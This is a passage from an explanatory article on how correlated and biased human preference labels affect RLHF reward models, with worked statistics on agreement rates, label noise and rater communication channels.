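# When raters talk: correlated preference labels, label noise and reward models

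## How preference labels train a reward model, and where independence is assumed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to score well. For many tasks, such as answering questions about grief or taxes, nobody can write that function, but most people can read two answers and pick the one they prefer. RLHF collects these choices and learns the reward function from them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring an objective from preferences between behaviours.

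Language models are usually trained on human preferences in three stages. The standard reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt. A ranking breaks down into comparisons between two responses to one prompt, and one rater's recorded choice on one comparison is a preference label. A second neural network, the reward model, learned from these labels to give any response a single number, higher for responses the raters would prefer. In the last stage, the language model (the "policy") answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted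 the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

In that last stage, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, so the policy can be rewarded for answers that fit a mistaken habit in the raters' labels. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that it still fits the same probability formula to the same labels. The assumptions about raters therefore still apply.

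### The Bradley–Terry model and its likelihood

A label records a choice and a reward is a number, so training needs a formula that links the two. The standard one is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A to the prompt, and σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

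To fit the model, a developer looks for the rewards under which the labels in hand would have been most probable. Write w for the winner of each comparison and l for the loser. With n labels, the quantity to maximise is

L = σ(r(w₁) − r(l₁)) × σ(r(w₂) − r(l₂)) × … × σ(r(wₙ) − r(lₙ))

Developers still take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and train the network on the average. For example, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, trained a reward model for web applications this way on 20,160 human choices.

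Multiplying the label probabilities together, as the product above does, assumes that the labels are independent given the rewards. For any two labels, the probability of seeing both equals the probability of one times the probability of the other *given the first*. The product leaves out that condition, which is valid only if learning one label wouldn't help someone who already knew the rewards guess the other. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), a paper on decision aids, introduces its version of the product with the words "assuming independence among pairwise comparisons". The assumption is easier to miss in the averaged logarithm that RLHF papers print, because the multiplication is no longer visible.

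The formula assumes that labels are independent once the rewards are known. Two raters who both pick an obviously better response will agree without violating this assumption. Their labels are dependent if they agree more often than the rewards alone would predict.

Suppose 20 raters label one comparison and 14 choose A. The best-fitting gap is log(14/6), about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.49 if the labels are independent. Now suppose only ten raters judged for themselves, seven of them choosing A, and each of the other ten copied a different one of them. The fitted gap is still 0.85, but the correct standard error is 0.69 because there are only ten independent judgments. This kind of copying doesn't bias the estimate, but ignoring it understates the standard error.

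### Three assumptions inside one product

The product rests on three separate claims about raters, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

The product is right for two raters who label the same comparison only if knowing that one erred gives no clue about whether the other did, meaning their error correlation ρ is zero. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), a statistics paper on human coding of texts, formalizes a version of this condition and notes that it is demanding, because errors must come from pure mistakes or inattention and not from biases related to the text's content. Preference labels will often violate it, since a fluent, confident, wrong answer can fool two raters who have never talked. Conversation is therefore one of several causes of correlated errors, and a positive ρ doesn't prove that the raters talked.

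Independence *across* comparisons is a separate assumption, and it can fail even with a single rater. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) treats outcomes as independent when a different person makes each comparison, and as probably dependent when one person makes several. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. These are far from 36 separate pieces of evidence, because the comparisons in a ranking constrain one another. Even four responses, which yield six comparisons, have only 24 possible orders, whereas six free choices between two options could come out in 64 ways. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They describe comparisons from one labelling task as "very correlated", and they fixed the overfitting by processing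 each prompt's comparisons together as one unit. This works because the dependent labels share a prompt, so the developer can identify them. If raters picked up a rule of thumb from one another in a chat room, it would link thousands of comparisons that have no prompt, response or rater in common, and grouping by prompt would not account for that dependence.

The formula also assumes that all raters share one target, since it has a single r with no subscript for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that this treats every label as coming from the same preference mechanism, although raters differ in expertise, attention and values. They worry that ignoring these differences can bias the rewards. They think the harder problem is deciding, before any fitting, whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust compromise. Whether raters share a target is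 largely separate from whether their labels are correlated, because raters with different tastes can label in isolation and raters with the same aims can make correlated errors.

Preference labels can be independent and still be biased. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) separate bias from correlation using a simple model of raters working under stress. If a fifth of all labels come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a soothing response, the overall preference for soothing responses rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), whether or not the labels are independent. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. Correlation reduces the precision gained from a given number of labels. Using illustrative figures, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working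 in clusters of 200 could provide only as much precision as 48 independent raters. That calculation assumes a correlation of 0.1, which is a guess, and they say that nobody has directly measured the correlation for RLHF raters.

### What counts as an error

A label is an error if it differs from the target answer, the choice the developer wants the label to capture. Label noise is the share of labels that are errors. In some projects, the written guidelines make one response correct, perhaps because the other contains a false claim or breaks a policy. In others, the target is whichever response most people in a stated population would choose.

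Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides raters' roles more finely. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about a community's preferences. Or they may hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Extending the developer's judgment and supplying evidence about facts both fit a guideline target, while evidence about a community's preferences fits a population target. Authority also fits a population target, though somewhat less neatly, because a rater with authority helps settle the question rather than reporting an existing answer.

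Suppose 65% of a population prefers response A, and a developer randomly samples raters from it who are careful, honest and work alone. About 35% of their labels will differ from the target answer, so label noise is 35%, even though those labels accurately report a minority preference. If the target were instead the answer that best follows a guideline, the same 35% would be errors, and clearer guidelines or better training should reduce them. The Bradley–Terry model fits both cases with the same reward gap, about 0.62, so a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the gap measures how lopsided people's tastes are or how hard the right answer is to spot.

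Which quality checks make sense also depends on the target. Agreement between raters and scores on gold items (comparisons whose target answer is known from an independent source) both suit a guideline target. Coyne considers them unsuitable when raters are meant to represent a population, since a population shouldn't be expected to agree, and advises passing on the percentage who chose each response instead of only the winner. Instructions can specify the target, as do the questions "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which set different kinds of target, but they are often vague. InstructGPT's instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left raters to guess whose view of harm was wanted. Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains part of the low agreement common in published datasets.

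### One label per comparison, or several

A developer with a fixed budget can collect one label on each of many comparisons, or collect several on each of fewer comparisons and combine them, usually by majority vote or averaging. Collecting one label per comparison covers more prompts, but the developer can't estimate how much raters disagree, because that takes at least two independent raters on the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) selected its datasets by this requirement.

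Both designs are in current use. The largest recent collections built on user votes have one label per comparison. They come from Arena, a public website where a user writes a prompt, sees the answers of two unnamed models and votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses one Arena release, which has about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) pooled that release with an earlier one and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on 155,577 of the votes. The 6,858 web-development comparisons that Chi and colleagues collected also have one label each, from the user who wrote the prompt.

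Datasets that rely on hired raters more often pay for repetition:

- Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people label each of 40,476 retained samples independently. They kept the three labels that agreed best and averaged them.
- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used three experts, from a pool of 16, on each of 5,651 comparisons. All three chose the same response 57.8% of the time.
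- *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has 3,516 labels on 1,350 pairs of responses, or about 2.6 per pair.
- Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, mixed the designs. Their 233,319 comparisons include 2,582 prompts that at least ten people labelled, and they published the individual choices.

Anyone judging such a dataset should check how the labels were filtered before release. HelpSteer3's procedure discards outlying labels and drops samples on which even the three closest labels are far apart. This may well give cleaner training data, but agreement among the remaining labels is no longer a fair measure of how often raters disagreed.

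Researchers still seem to regard one label per comparison as normal. *ResponseRank* (2025) started from a dataset with four labels per comparison and randomly discarded three of them "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". When each comparison has only one rater, correlated errors between raters on the same comparison cannot affect training, so the independence assumption that matters is the one across comparisons.

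### A project with 40 raters

InstructGPT had 33,000 prompts for its reward model. A hypothetical project of roughly that scale divides 30,000 comparisons among 40 raters, with one label per comparison and 750 per rater. The developer also sends 3,000 further comparisons to two randomly chosen raters each, which adds 6,000 labels, or 150 per rater on average.

The reward model trains on the 30,000 comparisons, but the developer can learn about agreement between raters only from the 3,000 shared comparisons. Forty raters form 780 possible pairs, so an average pair has fewer than four comparisons in common. That is far too few to judge any particular pair, so the developer will have to pool pairs into groups.

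The 30,000 comparisons also carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose that raters choose the longer response 60% of the time. If all the labels were independent, the standard error of that figure would be about 0.3 percentage points. But if the rate varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is about 0.8 points when the 60% is used to estimate what similar raters would do. Nearly all of that error comes from having only 40 raters. Doubling the number of raters would reduce it, but doubling the number of comparisons would hardly change it. This is true even if the raters never talk to each other. If they did talk and came to share a mistaken preference for longer responses, they would differ less from one another, and the figure would look more precise while moving further from the target.

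## How raters come to influence one another's labels

A mistaken preference for longer responses can spread between raters only if they communicate something, such as an answer ("I picked B"), an argument ("B invents a statistic") or a rule of thumb ("if both are correct, take the longer one"). An answer can change another rater's label only on that comparison. An argument may also affect labels on similar comparisons. A rule of thumb affects every comparison it seems to fit, including those that only one rater sees.

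In the hypothetical project with 40 raters and 36,000 labels, pairs of raters who compared answers on 200 of the shared comparisons could affect at most 400 labels. One chat message with a rule that fits one comparison in ten could affect 3,600 labels. The channels below start with the most direct, which is talk about a comparison that a rater has open, and end with pay rules that can make labels more alike without any conversation.

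### Talk about a live comparison

In its 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, a forerunner of InstructGPT, OpenAI allowed raters to talk before recording their choices. Raters could ask for clarification and discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls about points of disagreement. Most comparisons went to a single rater, so discussion could make that rater's label reflect the group's view, but there was usually no second label for it to affect. However, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, where discussion could raise measured agreement above what raters would have reached alone. The project's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, well above their usual rate.

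More detailed evidence of people working on live tasks together comes from crowdwork, in which companies post small online jobs for anyone who qualifies. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) draws on 118 interviews in India and 1,364 survey responses from workers on four platforms. Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple, passed jobs to each other. She took language tasks, such as judging search queries, and he took visual ones. Another worker, Kali, had her sons help her sort search terms. In the survey, about 10% of workers said they typically asked a forum, a friend or a relative when they didn't understand a task's instructions.

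A rater who hands a task to another rater goes further than one who asks for advice, because two accounts may then contain the same person's judgments. If both accounts received the same comparison, their labels would match, and the developer would have paid twice for one person's judgment.

### Meetings to settle disagreements

Some firms let raters answer separately and then bring together those who disagree. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters to Google, did this, according to the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025). Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees. One, a current employee who asked for anonymity, compared pairs of responses against a set of guidelines. Other raters then received the same cases, and those whose ratings differed held a "consensus meeting". In practice, the worker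 said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway a group's decision. Bansal also reports that researchers think such collaboration can improve accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment. One worker's account is good evidence that the meetings took place, but not of how often pressure, rather than a better argument, settled the outcome.

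It is also unclear whether Google trained any model on these ratings. Google told Bansal that the ratings are among many data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the meetings affected Google's evaluations and not the labels used to train a reward model. The statement doesn't rule out indirect effects, such as Google using the ratings to choose between two versions of a model.

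Before raters meet to resolve a disagreement, each has recorded a private label, which is one given before seeing or hearing anyone else's view of that comparison. After the meeting, the project may keep only the agreed label. If the raters in the 40-rater project disagreed on 800 of the 3,000 shared comparisons and met about each one, the final file would show perfect agreement on all 3,000. A developer with only that file couldn't tell that the raters had met. Raters may also apply the arguments from a meeting to later comparisons, so a forceful rater who attends dozens of meetings could spread one way of judging through a whole team.

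### Chat rooms and forums

Chat rooms are well suited to spreading rules of thumb because messages also reach people who took no part in the exchange. OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions in a shared chat room. In a 2021 project on summarising books, they kept in frequent contact with raters on Slack, a workplace chat service. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), also from OpenAI, describes using Slack to send instructions, gather feedback and discuss tasks. These later accounts mainly concern exchanges between raters and researchers, and only the account of the 2020 project expressly mentions raters discussing comparisons among themselves. However, many of the 2020 raters also worked on the 2021 project and could have brought habits they had picked up together.

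When a researcher answers one rater's question in a shared room, everyone who reads the answer may change how they label. If the labels are meant to follow a guideline, a correct answer should reduce errors and make the labels more alike. If they are meant to capture a population's preferences, the same answer may lead raters to label by the researcher's preferences instead of their own.

Developers often know much less about raters when another company manages them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) involved seven in-house annotators and 40 from an outside firm, working on AI answers based on retrieved documents. The researchers reached the in-house group through Slack groups, video calls and frequent meetings, but they could not contact the other 40 directly. A developer in that position would have to ask the firm whether its annotators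 had their own chat room.

GlobalLogic's raters had online forums where they could reach one another. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reported on a union's legal complaint about these "social spaces". The complaint concerned around 1,800 employees who rated and labelled material for Google's AI products. It alleged that the company banned talk about wages there while allowing other topics unrelated to work. In a recording that the union released, a manager urges staff to use the internal channels for memes and jokes. Nothing in Eidelson's report shows that the raters used the forums to discuss labels.

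These forums covered only part of Google's rating workforce. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. Each contractor's raters may form at least one separate group whose members can discuss the work with one another. A rule of thumb could then become standard at one contractor without reaching the others.

Public forums connect workers from different employers. For *How do Crowdworker Communities and Microtask Markets Influence Each Other?* (2018), Yang, van der Valk and colleagues collected 3.1 million messages from six forums for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace. They trained software to sort the messages by type, and a message could have several. About 55% were social, 25% cited ratings of jobs or the people posting them, and 18% described a worker's experience of doing a job. They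 left out the question-and-answer category because the software identified those messages poorly. Advice on how to answer a task would most likely fall in that category, so the percentages don't show how common such advice was.

### The Mechanical Turk network

*The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016) provides the most complete map of who talks to whom in such a workforce. In August and September 2015, the researchers posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid $1 and was open to every worker. Each worker chose a nickname, answered some questions and exchanged nicknames with other workers they knew, by any means they liked. Entering another worker's nickname created a link between the two. The worker then chose from lists how the two usually talked and what about.

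The task drew 10,354 workers, which Yin and colleagues consider close to a census of those active at the time. Of these, 1,389 (13.4%) were linked to at least one other worker, and there were 5,268 links in total. Linked workers had 7.6 links on average, but the median was two and one person had 321. The largest connected group had 994 workers, and the next largest had 49.

About 86% of linked pairs in this network talked only on forums, and 10% talked only through private channels such as instant messages or meeting in person. The most common topic was the jobs themselves, which 83% of linked pairs in the United States and 61% elsewhere discussed. Workers also discussed the people who post jobs, exchanged software tools and chatted about daily life. Chatting about daily life was more common outside the United States (30% of pairs, against 12.5%).

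The links may well undercount communication. A link required both workers to do the task and at least one to learn the other's nickname. Yin and colleagues paid nothing extra for reporting links, so that nobody would invent them, and some workers who talked probably didn't bother to report it. More importantly, people can pick up a rule of thumb from a forum without talking to the person who posted it. Of the workers with no links, 55.5%, or almost 5,000 people, said they regularly used a forum. The links may also overstate how much workers usually talk, since the task may have prompted some to talk for the first time.

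A link between two workers doesn't show that they shared labels. "Sharing" a job here mostly meant telling someone it was available, and none of the topics in the published results distinguishes this from discussing the answers. Yin and colleagues say workers might share answers, but they didn't measure it.

Direct copying between randomly chosen workers would be rare, since only about one in 10,000 of the roughly 53.6 million possible pairs among the 10,354 workers had a link. But workers don't arrive at random. Among linked workers who used Reddit's forum for finding good jobs, the average member had a link to 4.9% of the others who did the task on the same day, and to only 0.5% of those who did it on a different day. Yang and colleagues found that after a forum mentioned a batch of jobs, workers completed it 59% faster on average during the first hour. The labels in a batch that fills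 quickly may therefore come largely from readers of one forum.

The 13.4% figure comes from an open marketplace in 2015 and is a poor estimate for a hired team of 40, where every rater may belong to the same chat room.

### Reviewers who overrule

In OpenAI's 2021 book project, a second rater often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first rater could respond. Gray and colleagues describe a more hierarchical arrangement at LeadGenius, a business research platform that paid team leaders and junior managers to check work and answer questions. Such feedback gives the rater a verdict and often a reason, so it can affect the rater's later comparisons as well as the one under review.

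A reviewer may also replace the label. The rater may learn nothing from this, but the dataset now holds the reviewer's judgment under the rater's name. If the 40-rater project had four reviewers, and each checked the 7,500 singly labelled comparisons of ten raters and replaced 8% of the labels, each reviewer would supply 600 labels, almost as many as the 750 that each rater started with. An analyst who grouped the labels by rater would find those 600 spread across ten names and have no reason to suspect a common source.

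### Pay and dismissal tied to agreement

Raters can influence one another's labels without communicating if their pay depends on agreeing with each other. Suppose an employer scores raters by their agreement with a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who thinks B is better but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A will expect to match 70% of the time by choosing A and only 30% by honestly choosing B. Raters who reason this way will drift towards the label they expect most colleagues to choose, on every comparison they think someone might check. A chat room would make their guesses about the majority more accurate.

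Most documented incentives reward raters for agreeing with researchers. In its 2020 project, OpenAI paid raters by the hour but kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It later dismissed the weakest performers. For InstructGPT, it screened applicants partly on agreement with the researchers' rankings, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. Such rules pull labels towards the researchers' judgments, including their mistakes, and give raters less reason to copy one another.

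On Mechanical Turk, a client who posts a job can reject the work, and the worker then loses the payment and has a lower approval rate. Gray and colleagues report that even a rate in the low 90s shuts a worker out of most jobs. Workers therefore have a strong reason to find out what a client wants before answering. One interviewee, Fareed, relied on a childhood neighbour for advice on how to do certain tasks and on which clients would answer questions about their instructions. Nobody in these sources admits to changing an honest answer to match others, so the claim that workers do this is an inference from the incentive.

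Dismissing the raters who disagree most also makes the remaining raters more alike as a group, even if none of them changes a label. Coyne lists removing raters for unexpected answers among the choices every developer must make, and observes that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none. It isn't clear that removal helps. When OpenAI left out the labels of raters with poorer agreement in its 2020 project, the reward model got no better.

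### Causes that need no communication

Shared instructions are the most obvious cause of correlated labels among raters who have never been in contact. According to Bansal, GlobalLogic gave its raters new guidelines in April 2025 that allowed a model to repeat slurs or harassing text if the user had supplied them. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed. Raters who followed the new guidelines would all have changed their ratings at about the same time. The new ratings aren't errors if the guidelines define the target answer, but a developer who pooled labels from before and after the change would be training on two different targets.

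Raters can also agree because they have similar backgrounds. Most of GlobalLogic's early hires were teachers, and three quarters of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey were under 35. The effect of background is hard to separate from that of communication because people tend to talk to others like themselves. Yin and colleagues found that workers were more likely to have links with people who lived in the same country, had a similar length of experience and preferred the same kinds of task. Two linked workers might therefore agree more than average even if they never discussed a task.

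When a comparison is difficult, raters tend to rely on whatever they can judge. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on its Gemini model to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal about having to check the accuracy of an answer on astrophysics without knowing the subject. Raters in that position may all judge by the same visible features, such as length or a confident tone. They would then make a shared error, meaning that many of them depart from the target answer in the same direction.

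*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this goes beyond hard factual questions, because people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, the paper found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction. When the most inconsistent raters were removed, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

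AI tools are another shared influence on raters. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* studied models that point out flaws in an answer to help people judge it. The paper suggests that these critiques could raise agreement by alerting raters to problems they had missed, such as a slur they didn't recognise. But the same raters would also see any critiques that were wrong.

Working conditions can also affect a whole team at once. A GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that her time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, describes similar strains at Uber's AI training business. Neither report measures the effect on labels, but hurried raters may all skip the same checks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk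 suspect that stress makes raters favour soothing answers.

### Tracing the channels in a project

Raters under one manager often have the same guidelines, deadlines and chat room, so a list of channels is most useful alongside a dated record of everything else that could have moved their labels together. Someone running or auditing a project can work through these questions:

1. Who can talk to whom? List the raters by employer, team and shift, and put the question to each contractor in writing. Ask also whether any raters live together or recruited one another.
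2. Which chat rooms and forums do they use? Save the messages from official channels with their times, and search public forums for the project's name and for distinctive phrases from its instructions.
3. Do the instructions tell raters whether they may confer? Gray and colleagues suggest explicitly banning collaboration where a task needs independent answers, and they name training data for machine learning as an example.
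4. When do raters receive the shared comparisons? Two raters who have the same one open on the same afternoon can easily discuss it.
5. Does the system keep the first label after a meeting or review changes it? It should store both versions, with the times and the name of whoever made the change.
6. How many labels did each reviewer replace, and whose were they?
7. What do raters believe will get them paid, promoted or dismissed? Ask them as well as their managers, and find out whether "agreement" means agreement with researchers, with gold items or with other raters.
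8. When did the guidelines, time limits, AI tools or membership of the team change?
9. How do raters decide when the guidelines don't settle a comparison? Ask them separately and anonymously, and ask where they learned the method. If several raters give the same rule and it appears nowhere in the guidelines, look for it in the saved messages.

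## What agreement between raters says about label noise

Suppose again that raters in the hypothetical 40-rater project disagree on 800 of the 3,000 shared comparisons, so their agreement rate, A, is about 73%. A only measures how often raters match each other, whereas label noise depends on how often they match the target answer. Real projects publish similar rates, usually as evidence that their labels are good. The usual method of estimating label noise from A assumes that raters' errors are independent.

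### From agreement to noise

Take two raters who each match the target answer with probability p. A comparison has only two responses, so the raters agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, these outcomes have probabilities p² and (1 − p)². An error correlation of ρ adds ρp(1 − p) to each of them, which follows from the definition of a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. The total is

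A = p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Setting ρ to zero and solving for p gives the usual shortcut:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A at 73%, the square root is 0.678, p is 83.9% and label noise is 16.1%. (The equation has a second solution, in which raters are wrong 83.9% of the time. Developers rule it out by assuming that raters do better than a coin flip.) Keeping ρ in the equation gives

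p = (1 + √(1 − 2(1 − A)/(1 − ρ))) / 2

and the same 73% then fits very different levels of noise:

| Error correlation ρ | Accuracy p | Label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| 0.1 | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| 0.2 | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.3 | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 0.46 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the raters are no more accurate than coin flips but still agree 73% of the time, because they tend to be wrong together. For an agreement rate A, the largest possible ρ is 2A − 1.

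Noise also has a lower limit, whatever the correlation. Every disagreement contains exactly one error, so 27 disagreements in 100 comparisons mean at least 27 errors among 200 labels, or 13.5%. Noise would be that low only if the two raters were never wrong together. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore consistent with any noise level from 13.5% to 50%.

Collecting more shared comparisons doesn't help much. With 3,000 of them, the standard error of the 16.1% estimate is only about 0.6 percentage points, whereas raising ρ from 0 to 0.2 changes the estimate by more than 5 points. The shortcut also assumes the two raters are equally accurate, but that assumption matters less. If one rater were right 95% of the time and the other 75.6%, with independent errors, they would also agree on 73% of comparisons, and their average noise would be 14.7% instead of 16.1%.

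### Correlation from difficulty, and why a third rater adds little

Raters who have never communicated can still have a positive ρ if some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose that half the comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and that raters working alone get the other half right 70% of the time. Label noise is then 15%. The raters agree on all the easy comparisons and 58% of the hard ones, or 79% overall. From that agreement rate, the shortcut would estimate label noise at 11.9%. This is too low because one rater's error is a sign that the comparison was hard, which makes the other rater's error more likely and raises ρ to 0.18.

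Correlation of this kind is a reason to distrust the shortcut, but not the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which gives each comparison its own probability.

With three interchangeable raters per comparison, the share of unanimous comparisons, U, adds no information beyond the average agreement between pairs, A. Three raters choosing between two options can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so A = (1 + 2U)/3. In the deep-research dataset where three experts were unanimous 57.8% of the time, the pairwise agreement rate is therefore 71.9%, if the experts had only two options.

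Tracking which rater gave which label helps somewhat. With three raters, it gives three pairwise agreement rates, which are enough to estimate each rater's accuracy if errors are independent, but not enough to estimate ρ as well. With four or more raters, there are more agreement rates than accuracies, but the analyst must still assume something about the form of the correlation.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfectly reliable test to compare them with. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring the dependence between tests can bias estimates of their accuracy. Tests may be dependent because they measure the same substance in the blood or because they both miss mild cases, much as two raters may both fail on hard comparisons. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and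 Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that adding a term for this dependence left too little information in the data for a unique estimate.

### Researchers who agreed 95% of the time

OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts published unusually detailed agreement figures. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, counted two people as agreeing if they preferred the same summary, and left out comparisons on which either was indifferent. Where they gave a margin, it was one standard error:

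- On comparisons between summaries from one small model, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4 points) and raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2).
- Across the reward model's training data, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time (± 3) and with each other 72% of the time.
- In the main final evaluations, both rates were 73% (± 3 with researchers, ± 2 between raters).
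- Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

The researchers' agreement with each other also varied with difficulty, from about 65% to about 80%. On comparisons they had discussed, it was about 95%.

If the researchers' errors were independent both before and after discussion, the rise from 73% to 95% means noise fell from 16.1% to 2.6%. But if discussion left noise at 16.1% and only made the researchers err together, the same rise means ρ went from zero to 0.81 (1 − 0.05/0.27). Cases in between fit equally well, such as noise of 5.3% with a ρ of 0.5. We can't tell from the agreement rate which of these happened, and they have very different implications for whether raters should talk.

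The size of the rise is uncertain too, because the discussed comparisons weren't a random sample. If the researchers mostly discussed comparisons they had disagreed on, their initial agreement on those was well below 73%. If they favoured clear cases that would make good examples for raters, it may have been higher than 73%.

In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) advise caution about the 95% for a different reason. They cite classic psychological research on conformity and point out that reaching agreement through discussion doesn't necessarily improve a group's judgment.

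### What a vote of three reveals

Another result from the same project gives better evidence about ρ. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels on the same comparison, they took the most common choice of three raters, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting helps most when raters make different mistakes, so a smaller gain suggests more correlated mistakes.

If we assume that the researchers were always right, each rater's accuracy, p, is 72%, and a majority of three raters with independent errors would be right with probability 3p² − 2p³, or 80.9%. The majority's actual accuracy was 3.9 points lower. A correlation of ρ between each pair of raters' errors lowers the majority's accuracy by 3ρp(1 − p)(2p − 1), provided that these pairwise correlations capture all the dependence among the three raters (no third-order correlation). A shortfall of 3.9 points implies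 a ρ of about 0.15.

The raters' agreement with each other gives a second estimate of ρ, which doesn't match the first. Raters who are right 72% of the time and err independently would agree on only 59.7% of comparisons. These raters agreed on 72%, which implies a ρ of 0.31. A third-order correlation could reconcile the two estimates. A more likely explanation is that the researchers were sometimes wrong, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

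Suppose instead that each researcher was right 83.9% of the time, as the shortcut implies, and that the researchers' errors were independent of one another and of the raters' errors. Some of the raters' apparent mistakes would then be the researchers' mistakes, and a rater who matched researchers 72% of the time would be right 82.4% of the time. A majority of three such raters, if their errors were independent, would be right 91.8% of the time and match a researcher 78.4% of the time, only 1.4 points above the actual figure.

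| | If researchers are always right | If researchers are right 83.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 72% | 82.4% |
| Majority matches researcher, if raters are independent | 80.9% | 78.4% |
| ρ implied by the actual 77% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Two raters match each other, if independent | 59.7% | 71.0% |
| ρ implied by the actual 72% | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The second column is more believable because its two estimates of ρ are close together and close to zero. Sampling error could account for the small correlation that remains. The paper gives no margin of error for the 77%, but the standard errors of its other agreement rates are between 2 and 4 points. If the researchers' true agreement rate were 69%, one standard error lower, independence would predict 77.4% for the majority vote. Differences in difficulty could also produce a ρ of this size.

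This suggests that raters who shared a chat room still made largely independent errors on these comparisons. But the evidence is weak, because the calculation combines figures from different subsets of the data. It also can't detect errors that raters shared with the researchers, who taught them the task and explained some of their own choices during training. If both groups favoured summaries with some irrelevant feature, the calculation would count those choices as correct. This was arguably no problem for Stiennon and colleagues, since they defined a good summary as one that was good by their own judgment. It matters more for a developer who wants to capture the preferences of a wider population.

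### InstructGPT and more recent figures

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement in two groups of raters. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). A separate "held-out" group agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3 points), although its members had not taken the screening test. The 95% intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

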